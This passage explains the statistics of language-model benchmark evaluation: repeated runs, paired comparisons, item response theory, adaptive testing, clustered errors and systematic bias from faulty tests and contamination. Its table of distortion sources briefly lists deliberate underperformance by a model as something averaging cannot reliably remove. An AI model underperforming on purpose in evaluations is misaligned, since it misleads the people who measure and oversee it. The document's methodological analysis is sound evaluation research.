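Most evaluators want to know which of two models is better, but a single run of each can easily rank them in the wrong order. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each configuration 30 times and found that the best of four reasoning strategies on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, beat its nearest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs.

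If both models attempt the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item. This is a paired comparison. An easy item raises both scores and a hard one lowers both, so much of the difference between items cancels (as does any distortion that affects both models equally). The run noise doesn't cancel, because the two models' runs are independent and their variances add. For models A and B,

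Var(A − B) = [Var(p_A,i − p_B,i) + (σ_ε,A² + σ_ε,B²)/k]/n

If two models both have the variances of the running example, and their pass probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across items, the item part of the variance of their difference is 2 × 0.18 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.036, and the run noise is 0.12. With 200 items and one run each, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 if the models had attempted separate sets of items. Five runs reduce it to 1.7 points, and unlimited runs to 1.3. Repeated runs can therefore reduce the variance of the difference by a factor of at most 4.3, compared with 1.33 for each model's own score.

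A correlation of 0.9 is high but plausible. Run noise lowers the correlation between observed scores, so a correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.68 in single runs. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for correlations between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks.

Wang measured the two parts of the paired variance across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that run noise is usually the larger part. Without pairing or averaging, a typical pair of models with accuracies near 50% on HumanEval (164 programming problems) must differ by about 11 points to reach significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points.

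The effect is stronger for models that are nearly the same. Wang tracked the SWE-bench Verified scores of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model). The standard error from the items was about a sixth of that from run noise, which implies a variance ceiling of about 37. With one attempt per item, the paired difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each item over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5 standard errors. The models kept training between checkpoints, so these are not pure repeats, but the averaging reduces run noise in the same way.

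So Zhou and colleagues' low ceiling and Wang's large gains don't conflict. The ceiling applies to a single model's score, which includes all the variation between easy and hard items, whereas the gains apply to the difference between two models' scores, where most of that variation cancels out. The benefit of repeated runs also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, Wang found that item noise made up most of the paired variance at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise made up most of it at 0.8, while the total hardly changed. Most of Zhou's models ran at 0.3, close to the lower setting.

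Pairing and averaging still can't separate models that are very close on a small benchmark. Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared neighbors with a paired method, using all five runs. Twelve of the 15 neighboring pairs remained unresolved at the 95% level, including those among the top three models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini differed by 0.6 points, and run noise alone gave that difference a standard error of about 1.4 points. More runs would reduce the run noise, but the difference between the models would still vary from problem to problem. In Miller's hypothetical case with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By his formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6.

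A statistically significant difference can also be unimportant. Wang imagines one model that answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that is correct 61% of the time. Enough runs will show that the second is better on average. But if each model answers every question many times and submits its most common answer, both get everything right.

### Repeats that are not independent

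These gains all depend on the runs being independent attempts. If run noise has correlation r between any two runs of the same item, the run-noise term changes from σ_ε²/k to σ_ε²(r + (1 − r)/k), which never falls below rσ_ε². When r = 1, extra runs do not reduce the term at all.

Software can return a stored response in place of a new run without the evaluator noticing. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent repeated grading requests to AI judges through a gateway that reused stored responses for identical requests. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical, so the judges seemed perfectly consistent and the measured variance between repeats was zero. Anand discovered the fault because he had logged the identifier of every response. The same gateway would also reuse responses in repeated runs of a system under test.

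In the running example, an evaluator with this fault would see five identical results on every item. She would estimate σ_ε² as 0 and σ_b² as 0.24, and conclude that she had measured benchmark accuracy exactly, although the standard error would still be 1.73 points. For generalized accuracy, she would get the correct standard error of 3.46 points if she computed it from item averages, but only 1.55 points if she pooled the 1,000 results.

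Zhou and colleagues could not rule out stored responses in their data. They checked whether pass rates differed between the first and later runs and found no sign that they did, but this check would miss a stored response served in all five runs. Such reuse would produce an intraclass correlation near 1, which only Qwen-Turbo approached, at 0.95. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes the repeat number in the key for each stored response, so a second run can't retrieve the answer from the first. This doesn't prevent caching by the model's provider, so response identifiers are still worth logging. For long agent tasks, identical transcripts would also suggest stored responses, since Bjarnason and colleagues' agents soon diverged even at temperature zero.

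## Adding items to a benchmark

Adding items reduces the part of the error that comes from the choice of items, which repeated runs can't do. In the running example, if the evaluator draws the new items independently from the population she wants to know about, the standard error for generalized accuracy falls from 3.46 points with 200 items to 1.73 with 800 and 0.87 with 3,200.

Most benchmarks grow in other ways. Their builders write variations on a template, ask several questions about one text, or translate a question into ten languages. Many of the items are also far too easy for the newest systems. A new item then adds less information than the formula implies, either because its result is predictable or because it largely repeats an earlier item.

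### How much an item reveals about ability

For estimating generalized accuracy, every randomly drawn item counts the same. For estimating ability, the item's difficulty matters. The two-parameter item response model places a system's ability η (most papers write θ) and an item's difficulty β on the same scale. The probability of a pass is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(η − β)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply P rises around that point. If a = 1, the unit of the scale is a logit, so one more unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds of a pass.

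For a result x, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to P is (x − P)/(P(1 − P)), as for any pass/fail item. P rises with ability at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope with respect to ability is the product of the two, a(x − P). Since x has variance P(1 − P), the Fisher information is

I(η) = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. With a = 1, a well-matched item has information 0.25. An item that is 3 logits too easy has P = 0.953 and information 0.045, about 1/5.5 as much. An item 3 logits too hard has the same information as the easy one. With 200 well-matched items, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.14 logits. Reaching the same standard error with the easy items takes about 1,100 of them. Higher discrimination raises the peak but also narrows it. With a = 2, a well-matched item has information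 1, and an item 3 logits too easy has only 0.01.

An evaluator can still estimate a pass rate of 95% more precisely than one of 50%, as the pass/fail formula showed. But near 95%, the pass rate hardly changes with ability, so even a precise pass rate leaves ability uncertain.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of ability is the value at which the slopes a(x − P) sum to zero over all items. It therefore depends on the total discrimination of the items that the system passed, and two systems with equal accuracy can get different estimates. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give the example of two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. Their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6, because the first model did better on the harder items, which also discriminated more. (The paper's model has a third parameter, for lucky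 guesses.)

Such reordering could just be noise. To check, the researchers split each benchmark's items at random into two halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.981 when they used ability and 0.943 when they used accuracy. The Spearman-Brown formula, which relates a test's reliability to its length, implies that accuracy rankings would need roughly three times as many items to be as consistent as ability rankings. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with far more items, using ability instead of accuracy raised the correlation only from 0.994 to 0.996.

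### Saturation

A benchmark's items become too easy as systems improve. Suppose two systems differ in ability by half a logit. On items that match the weaker one, they pass 50% and 62%, and the expected gap reaches 1.96 standard errors with about 125 items. On items 3 logits easier, they pass 95.3% and 97.1%, and it takes about 860 items to reach the same threshold.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score reached so far. Of the 60 text benchmarks it studied, 29 had high or very high saturation. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. The share with high or very high saturation rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test set private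 made no visible difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private.

Part of that last result is built into the measure. The saturation index compares the score gap between the first and fifth models with the gap's standard error, which depends on the number of items. For a benchmark of n items, the formula uses √n in place of n so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the analysis. If the top model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 10,000 items, the formula uses 100 items and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. Treating all 10,000 as independent would put the index near zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full item counts, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on how many independent items a benchmark contains.

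Adding items of the same difficulty to a saturated benchmark restores some precision, but as shown above, it takes many items to gain a little. Harder items achieve the same gain with far fewer additions. Neither helps if the grading is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, some of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions, according to Akhtar and colleagues.

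### Choosing items adaptively

If items differ so much in information, the evaluator can use fewer runs by picking the most informative items for each system. Computerized adaptive testing starts with a guess at the system's ability, gives it an item that is informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. It stops when the standard error, one over the square root of the accumulated information, falls below a threshold. ATLAS, which Li and colleagues built, picks at random among the five most informative items to avoid overusing a few of them.

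With a threshold of 0.1, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. Results like this underlie the paper's claim of savings of up to 90%. But comparing ATLAS with the full item bank is generous to it, because a random sample also uses far fewer items. The table compares ATLAS with 100 randomly chosen items. Each error is the average absolute difference from the full-bank result.

| Benchmark | Items used by ATLAS | Ability error: ATLAS | Ability error: 100 random items | Accuracy error: ATLAS | Accuracy error: 100 random items |
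|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Choosing items adaptively required 30% to 59% fewer items for roughly equal errors in accuracy, and it estimated ability clearly better on two of the three benchmarks. The HellaSwag figures also suggest that the calculated standard errors were too small. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 have an average size of 0.08, about half of what the researchers observed. The standard-error calculation assumes that the item parameters are exactly right and that the items are independent, and a failure of either assumption could explain the gap.

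Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, took on the harder problem of predicting a model's accuracy on tasks it had not attempted. They ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and fitted a statistical model with several abilities instead of one. The average error over 112 unseen tasks was below 7 points after 16 adaptively chosen items and below 6 after 128. If the error had fallen as 1/√n, eight times as many items would have cut it by almost two thirds, so most of the remaining error probably came from something that more items of this kind could not reduce, such as strengths peculiar to the unseen tasks. Items also differ in cost, by a factor of 60 between two of the tasks with GPT-4o. Choosing items by their information per expected token cut the tokens needed for a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000.

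When the aim is to rank models, testing can stop once neighboring models are far enough apart. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) applied this rule to tasks with partial credit, such as summarization and translation. Using 2% of the items, it produced rankings with a Kendall's τ of 0.75 against the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. This means about 87% of model pairs were in the right order instead of 81%. The 2% excludes calibration, in which other models attempt every item so that researchers can estimate item difficulty. With calibration included, the method reduces total testing only after about 70 model evaluations.

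Calibration is the main practical obstacle. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark, where new items are most expensive, may not have a calibrated item bank. Calibrations also go out of date. Li and colleagues calibrated items from the science benchmark ARC on models released before May 2024, then tested ATLAS on later models. The average error in its ability estimates was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

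The pass rate on adaptively chosen items is not an estimate of accuracy, because a test that selects items with P near 0.5 will give strong and weak systems similar pass rates. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the raw rate may be far from the rate on the complete benchmark. The evaluator has to correct for the selection, as *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes. The usual correction keeps the observed results and fills in the item response model's predicted pass probability for every item the system did not attempt, so the quality of the correction depends on that model.

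Those predictions are least reliable for the weakest and strongest systems. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, computed the information of 29,309 items at the abilities of 12 models. At the strongest model's ability, 88.0% of the items had estimated information below 0.0001, less than 1/2,500 of that of a well-matched item with a = 1. The share was 70.2% for the weakest model and 20.9% at the 25th percentile of ability. Some of these items are far too easy or too hard, but the calculation also treats each item's difficulty as known exactly, although it was estimated from the results of 12 models. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in difficulty, the shares at the two extremes fell to 6.5% and 9.3%.

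Mandujano Reyes then tried to recover the full ranking of the models from selected items. Ranking by accuracy on the 1,000 items with the highest estimated information gave a Kendall's τ of 0.69, and averaging over the uncertainty in difficulty raised it to 0.87. Random sets of 1,000 items gave around 0.89, and neither selection rule reliably beat random choice at any subset size. He attributes this to the reference ranking, which came from the same fitted model and was easy to recover with any reasonable subset. Only 2 of the 66 pairs of models had clearly different abilities, so there was also little to recover.

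### The effective number of items

Adding up the information from each item requires local independence, which means that among systems of equal ability, the result on one item does not help predict the result on another. Two questions that depend on the same obscure theorem violate this condition, because a system that knows the theorem will probably answer both correctly.

Suppose that n results each have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

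Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. Independent items would give the same variance if there were

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective number of items. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ and never passes it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found an extreme case in repeated ratings of the same item by a language model. With correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

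Correlations between different items are much weaker, but a large benchmark has so many pairs of items that even weak correlations limit what more items can add. A 2026 analysis of Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, fitted a two-parameter model to the results of 70 language models on about 1,000 items. After accounting for ability, the remaining correlation between items was about 0.0008, which implies a ceiling near 1,263 effective items (1/0.0008 gives 1,250 because of rounding). At that correlation, 100 items provide as much information as 93 independent items, 1,000 as much as about 556, and 10,000 as much as about 1,111, so going from 1,000 items to 10,000 adds the equivalent of about 555 independent items.

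These figures rest on strong assumptions. The analysis treats all items as equally informative, which they are not, and assumes that an item's information is unrelated to its correlation with other items. It also applies a correlation measured across 70 models to the error for a single model. The ceiling applies only to the ability that Omni-MATH measures, and it depends on the estimation method even when the data are the same. The value of 0.0008 comes from the rate at which measured information falls behind the number of items. Averaging the correlations directly, with a correction for bias, gives 0.0019 and a ceiling of about 518, while weighting the pairs of items by their information gives a ceiling of about 746.

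An evaluator would like to know ρ before paying for thousands of items, but can't estimate it well from a small set. With subsets of 200 items, the estimates averaged 0.0015 with a standard deviation of 0.0010. The range within one standard deviation of that average puts the ceiling between 400 and 2,000 items, and the range within two includes a correlation of zero, which would mean no ceiling. With 800 items, the standard deviation fell to 0.00025.

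Li and colleagues report the same kind of leftover correlation for their five benchmarks, with averages from 0.002 to 0.011. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well, which is right for a short test. At HellaSwag's average of 0.004, the 41 adaptive items still count as 35 independent items. But a correlation that looks negligible for any one pair of items can matter across a full benchmark. Under the assumptions of the Omni-MATH analysis, a correlation of 0.011 would reduce ARC's 839 usable items to the equivalent of about 82 independent ones. That number is only a rough guide, because measured correlations this small are sensitive to bias.

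The ceiling exists only if each new item is correlated with all the earlier ones. A correlation shared by every pair of items is equivalent to one random shift in all of a system's results on the benchmark. Such a shift could arise if the system's training data happened to include the forum the problems came from. With a variance of 0.24 per result and a correlation of 0.0008, the shift has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and adding items from the same source would not reduce it. If items are correlated only within small groups, there is no ceiling, because each new group adds information.

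### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors give accurate error bars when the evaluator can identify the groups. Miller's formula adds up the items' deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. In the earlier example of 100 pairs whose two items always agree, with 60 pairs passed and 40 failed, the totals are 0.8 for each passed pair and −1.2 for each failed pair. The sum of squares is 60 × 0.64 + 40 × 1.44 = 96, and (√96)/200 is 4.9 points, the correct figure for 100 independent items. If deviations within a cluster are unrelated, their products cancel on average and the formula returns the ordinary standard error.

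Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. The effective numbers in the last column follow from the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
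| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Templates can have a stronger effect than shared passages. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. Results within a rule had an average correlation of 0.896, so the benchmark is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation widens the 95% interval at 75% accuracy from ±1.2 points to ±7.5. When the test treated each rule as one observation, none of the four closest comparisons between top models showed a significant difference. By the formula for n_eff, 45 questions on one rule are equivalent to 1.11 independent questions and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.12, so the only useful way to enlarge such a benchmark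 is to add rules.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are fewer than about 50 clusters, a common threshold cited in *GYROval* (2026). In simulations of small benchmarks, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on these standard errors fail, and it recommends a Bayesian model of the clusters instead. Replacing n with n_eff in a formula for pass/fail results is only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives this warning for attack prompts that come from a few templates.

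Clustered standard errors also can't detect a correlation that runs through the entire benchmark. If the evaluator puts all items into one cluster, the deviations from the mean sum to zero by definition, so the calculated error is zero. A shift that affects all of one system's results equally can't be detected from those results alone, which is why the Omni-MATH analysis needed many models.

### What pooling gains and what it assumes

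Clustered standard errors only describe the uncertainty, but a mixed model can reduce it by analyzing many items and systems together. In Keller and colleagues' version, the log-odds of a pass depend on the system's ability and the item's difficulty. The difficulties come from a common bell curve, whose spread the model estimates from the data. Results from all 22 of their language models contribute to each item's difficulty estimate. A hierarchical Bayesian model works similarly, with explicit prior distributions for the unknowns and as many levels as the evaluation has, such as items within tasks within domains.

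The gain is easiest to see for a small group of items. Suppose that an evaluation has many tasks with 20 items each, that the average accuracy is 60%, and that true accuracies differ between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. A system passes 16 of the 20 items on one task. That result alone has a sampling variance of about 0.24/20 = 0.012, while the variance between tasks is 0.01. The best weighted average of the task's own result and the overall average gives the task's result a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.012), or 45%. The estimate becomes 69% instead of 80%, and its standard error falls from 11.0 to 7.4 points, as if the task had 44 items. *HiBayES*, by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at UK AISI, presents such models, designed with evaluations of fewer than 20 data points in mind.

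The gain can be more modest across benchmarks. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits each model's ability into a general part and an offset for each benchmark, with a prior that pulls the offsets toward zero. In tests of 70 models on five benchmarks, this method gave stable estimates from 3% of the items. Sharing information across benchmarks and metrics reduced the prediction error by up to 10%.

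This requires assumptions. In the example, the evaluator assumes that the task is an ordinary member of its family. If the system truly solves 80% of such items, the weighted estimate is too low by 11 points on average, and the error bar does not reflect that bias. Liao and colleagues assume local independence in addition to their priors. A mixed model that gives each cluster its own random shift also assumes that any two items within a cluster are equally correlated and that this correlation is the same in all clusters. Miller's formula does not assume this, so *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests applying both and treating a disagreement between their results as a sign that the clusters differ. Keller and colleagues note that evaluators can check some of a mixed model's assumptions against the results, and that a failed check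 can expose a flaw in the benchmark.

Statistical models that pool data across systems often treat the systems as a sample from a population. This assumption is harder to check, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) questions whether it holds for language models. Developers build many of these from other models, and each release changes the mix. Item difficulties estimated from last year's models may not apply to a new kind of system.

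### Items from a narrower population

All of these methods assume that the items come from the population the evaluator cares about. Suppose that three quarters of the target population are short problems, of which a system solves 68%, and one quarter are long problems, of which it solves 36%. The system's generalized accuracy is then 60%. If the benchmark contains only short problems, the system's score approaches 68% as the benchmark grows. The RMSE is 8.7 points with 200 items and 8.0 with 20,000, where almost all of it is bias. A random sample of just 40 items from the full population has an RMSE of 7.7 points, which is lower than a benchmark of only short problems can reach with any number of items.

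If the evaluator knows the shares of short and long problems, she can sample each type separately and weight the results by those shares. This stratified sampling lowers the standard error by only about 4% here, but it guarantees that both types are present. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 17.1% used random or stratified sampling for at least some of their items, while 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were at hand. Synthetic examples, which appeared in 47.5% of the benchmarks, make a benchmark larger but not necessarily more representative. Adaptive selection can narrow the coverage further by favoring a few informative skills, so Li and colleagues recommend explicit limits on the mix of topics.

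Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out when a finite test can support a claim about a wider family of tasks. They consider an evaluator who wants to estimate a system's average performance in each of m environments, such as different user groups or types of document. If nothing connects the environments, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m, because good performance in one environment does not guarantee good performance in another. If a single mix of items overlaps well with all the environments, the evaluator can reweight the same results for each one, and the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of m.

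A claim that a system is always correct is much harder to support. Wu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of systems, no feasible number of black-box tests can distinguish a perfect system from one that fails only on a few untested cases. An evaluator who tests addition on a million random pairs of numbers can estimate the error rate very precisely, but she can't rule out that the system always fails on some rare pattern of digits.

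## Systematic distortion that averaging cannot remove

Most of the calculations so far set the distortion d to zero. The clumsy prompt format from earlier lowers a system's accuracy from 65% to 60%, so d = −0.05. The item offsets and the run noise average out as items accumulate, but d doesn't, so the average score settles on θ + d, which is 60%. Least squares and maximum likelihood both give this average, so they converge to 60% as fast as they would converge to the true 65% if d were zero.

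### The data fix only the sum

An evaluator who suspects a distortion d cannot estimate both θ and d from the scores alone. Least squares would minimize Σ(x_i − θ − d)², which is smallest whenever θ + d equals the average score, regardless of how much of that average is θ and how much is d. The gaps between the scores and the fitted value are also the same for every split, so checking how well the model fits can't show which split is right.

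For Gaussian scores with a known variance σ², the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is n(x̄ − θ − d)/σ². The slope with respect to d is the same expression, because raising either unknown by one point raises the predicted score by one point. With two unknowns, Fisher information is a matrix that has the variances of the two slopes on its diagonal and their covariance in the other two places. Here all four entries are equal:

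I_n(θ, d) = (n/σ²) × [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

Each inner bracket is a row. The determinant is (n/σ²)² × (1 × 1 − 1 × 1), which is zero for every n. Using ten times as many items makes every entry ten times as large, but the rows stay identical, so the matrix still has no inverse. The evaluator can estimate the sum θ + d with variance σ²/n, but the data contain no information about how that sum divides into accuracy θ and distortion d. The same holds for pass/fail scores, with p(1 − p) in place of σ².

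Li and Yeh (2011), in *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse*, cite a general theorem that when the information matrix has no inverse, the unknowns have no unbiased estimator with finite variance, although some functions of them may have one (here, the sum). They list three remedies, which are using prior information, accepting a biased estimator, or imposing a constraint. Their example is a radio receiver that has to estimate both the signal and the channel it came through. Doubling one and halving the other would produce the same reception, so engineers set one transmitted symbol in advance. A benchmark percentage with an ordinary error bar also relies on a constraint, d = 0.

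### More data, worse intervals

The RMSE in this example can't fall below 5 points, as the biased form of the Cramér-Rao bound showed. For one run per item, the table also gives the chance that the usual 95% interval (the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contains the true accuracy of 65%.

| Items | Standard error (points) | RMSE (points) | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
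|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 89% |
| 96 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 83% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 70% |
| 800 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.5% |
| 20,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 | practically zero |

At 96 items, the variance equals the squared distortion. Beyond that, the distortion accounts for most of the error, and further items mainly narrow the interval around the wrong value. With 200 items, the distortion is 1.44 standard errors, so the interval excludes the true value whenever the average falls more than 0.52 standard errors below 60%, which happens about 30% of the time. With 2,000 items, the distortion is 4.56 standard errors, and the interval contains the true value only if the average is at least 2.6 standard errors above 60%.

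Extra runs have a similar effect. With unlimited runs on the same 200 items, the RMSE falls only from 6.1 to 5.8 points, while the chance that the interval contains the true value drops from 70% to 62%.

*Missing data as data* uses a measure from survey research that rates a flawed sample by the size of the simple random sample with the same mean squared error. By that measure, 200 items with the clumsy prompt are equivalent to about 61 items with a good one, and an unlimited number are equivalent to about 91.

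Large surveys have failed in this way. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 points, although a simple standard error for a sample of that size is about 0.1 point.

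Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the same decline with AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Messing had three judges score 4,676 of these matches with five prompts each, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the truth. Intervals from a single judge and prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the truth only 78% of the time. This is a milder decline than in the table, partly because some combinations of judge and prompt were close to the overall average. (A judge can also be wrong in ways that all 15 combinations share, which this test would not detect.)

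### When the size of the distortion is uncertain

An evaluator rarely knows d, but she may have a belief about its likely size. Suppose she represents that belief by a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Suppose also that her prior on θ is uninformative, meaning that before the test she considers every accuracy equally plausible whatever d is. Since θ equals the average score minus the distortion and the sampling error, her variance for θ after the test is

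Var(θ | data) = τ² + σ²/n

If τ is 5 points, her standard deviation for θ is 6.1 points after 200 items and 5.0 after 20,000, and no number of items brings it below τ. Her 95% interval is ±11.9 points with 200 items and can't become narrower than ±9.8. Her belief about d doesn't change, because for every possible distortion some accuracy would explain the scores equally well.

Other evidence can lower the limit. If she knew the accuracy to within a standard deviation of 10 points from earlier tests with unrelated flaws, unlimited items would reduce her uncertainty to 4.5 points instead of 5. The improvement comes from the earlier tests, however, and she can't use the new test's scores to check whether her choice of τ was reasonable.

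### Shifts from wording, settings and context

A single number d hides where the distortion comes from. The equation by Jo and Wilson that separates the sources is

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

Here φ_i is the score on item i, and θ_i is the system's true score on that item, which is θ + b_i in the measurement equation. The shift s depends on the item's wording x_i, r depends on settings h such as temperature, and g depends on the context c, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question). The dots stand for other sources of shift. In this form, r and g are the same for every item, so, unlike s, they go entirely into d.

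Jo and Wilson give θ_i a definite meaning by assuming that s averages to zero over all the natural ways of wording a question. Without an assumption like this, anyone could add five points to s and subtract five from θ_i without changing their sum, the same problem that arises with θ and d. Settings and context also need a reference point, since a temperature can raise or lower a score only relative to another temperature.

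Jo and Wilson prove that the average over many rewordings of an item converges to θ_i + δ_i, where δ_i is the average shift under the rewording method. Rewording therefore replaces the distortion of the original wording with that of the method, which is an improvement if the new wordings are closer to natural ones.

In one experiment on seven small open models and eight tasks, accuracy with the original wording differed from the average over 20 rewordings by up to 15 points, and the direction depended on the model. On a task about rhymes, a Llama model scored lower with the original wording than with the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model scored higher. On questions about causation, the smaller of two Qwen models and the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher than their larger counterparts with the original wording, but the larger models scored higher with the rewordings. Differences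 were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, between 0 and 8 points on a movie-recommendation task.

### What each kind of averaging removes

Averaging over runs, items or settings can remove a distortion only if the distortion varies across them and its positive and negative errors cancel. The table shows how the main sources of distortion usually behave.

| Source | Varies over runs | Varies over items | Varies over models | Varies over settings | Averaging that helps |
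|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | no | yes | yes | yes | over several wordings |
| Wrong answer keys and faulty tests | no | yes | yes | little | over items, but only if the faults cancel |
| Contamination | no | yes | yes | little | none |
| Infrastructure limits | partly | yes | yes | yes | over days, for temporary faults |
| Weak elicitation | no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Deliberate underperformance | possibly | possibly | yes | possibly | none that is reliable |

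Distortion from prompt wording is the easiest kind to reduce by averaging, because an evaluator can write more prompts. When Messing compared ways of using a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the error with a single prompt stopped falling once the evaluation had used every available question. Spreading the extra calls over several prompts cut the error to about half. The four prompts in that analysis gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, so wording mattered little there. A fifth prompt didn't ask for a letter answer, and many responses ended before giving one. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Averaging a broken prompt with four good ones reduces the error it causes but doesn't remove it.

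Wrong answer keys and faulty tests vary from item to item, but adding items will not average them out if most of the faults turn passes into fails, because new items from the same source will bring the same proportion of faults. The average shift stays in d, and only the variation around it behaves like an item offset. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. One test required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. The 64 runs gave a precise estimate of how often o3 failed such problems, but software engineers had to find the cause.

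Faults can also push scores up. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some had overly strict tests, while others had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. By then, the best model had reached a pass rate of 80.3%. If the estimate is right, at most about 70 points of that came from sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

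Contamination occurs when a model has seen test items or their solutions in training. It varies by model and item, and for any one model it mostly raises scores. In OpenAI's probes, models from three developers reproduced details of the original problems or fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identifier. Contamination can also hide faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description did not. Faulty tests like these lower scores, so the two distortions may partly cancel for a contaminated model, and the size of each cannot be determined from the score.

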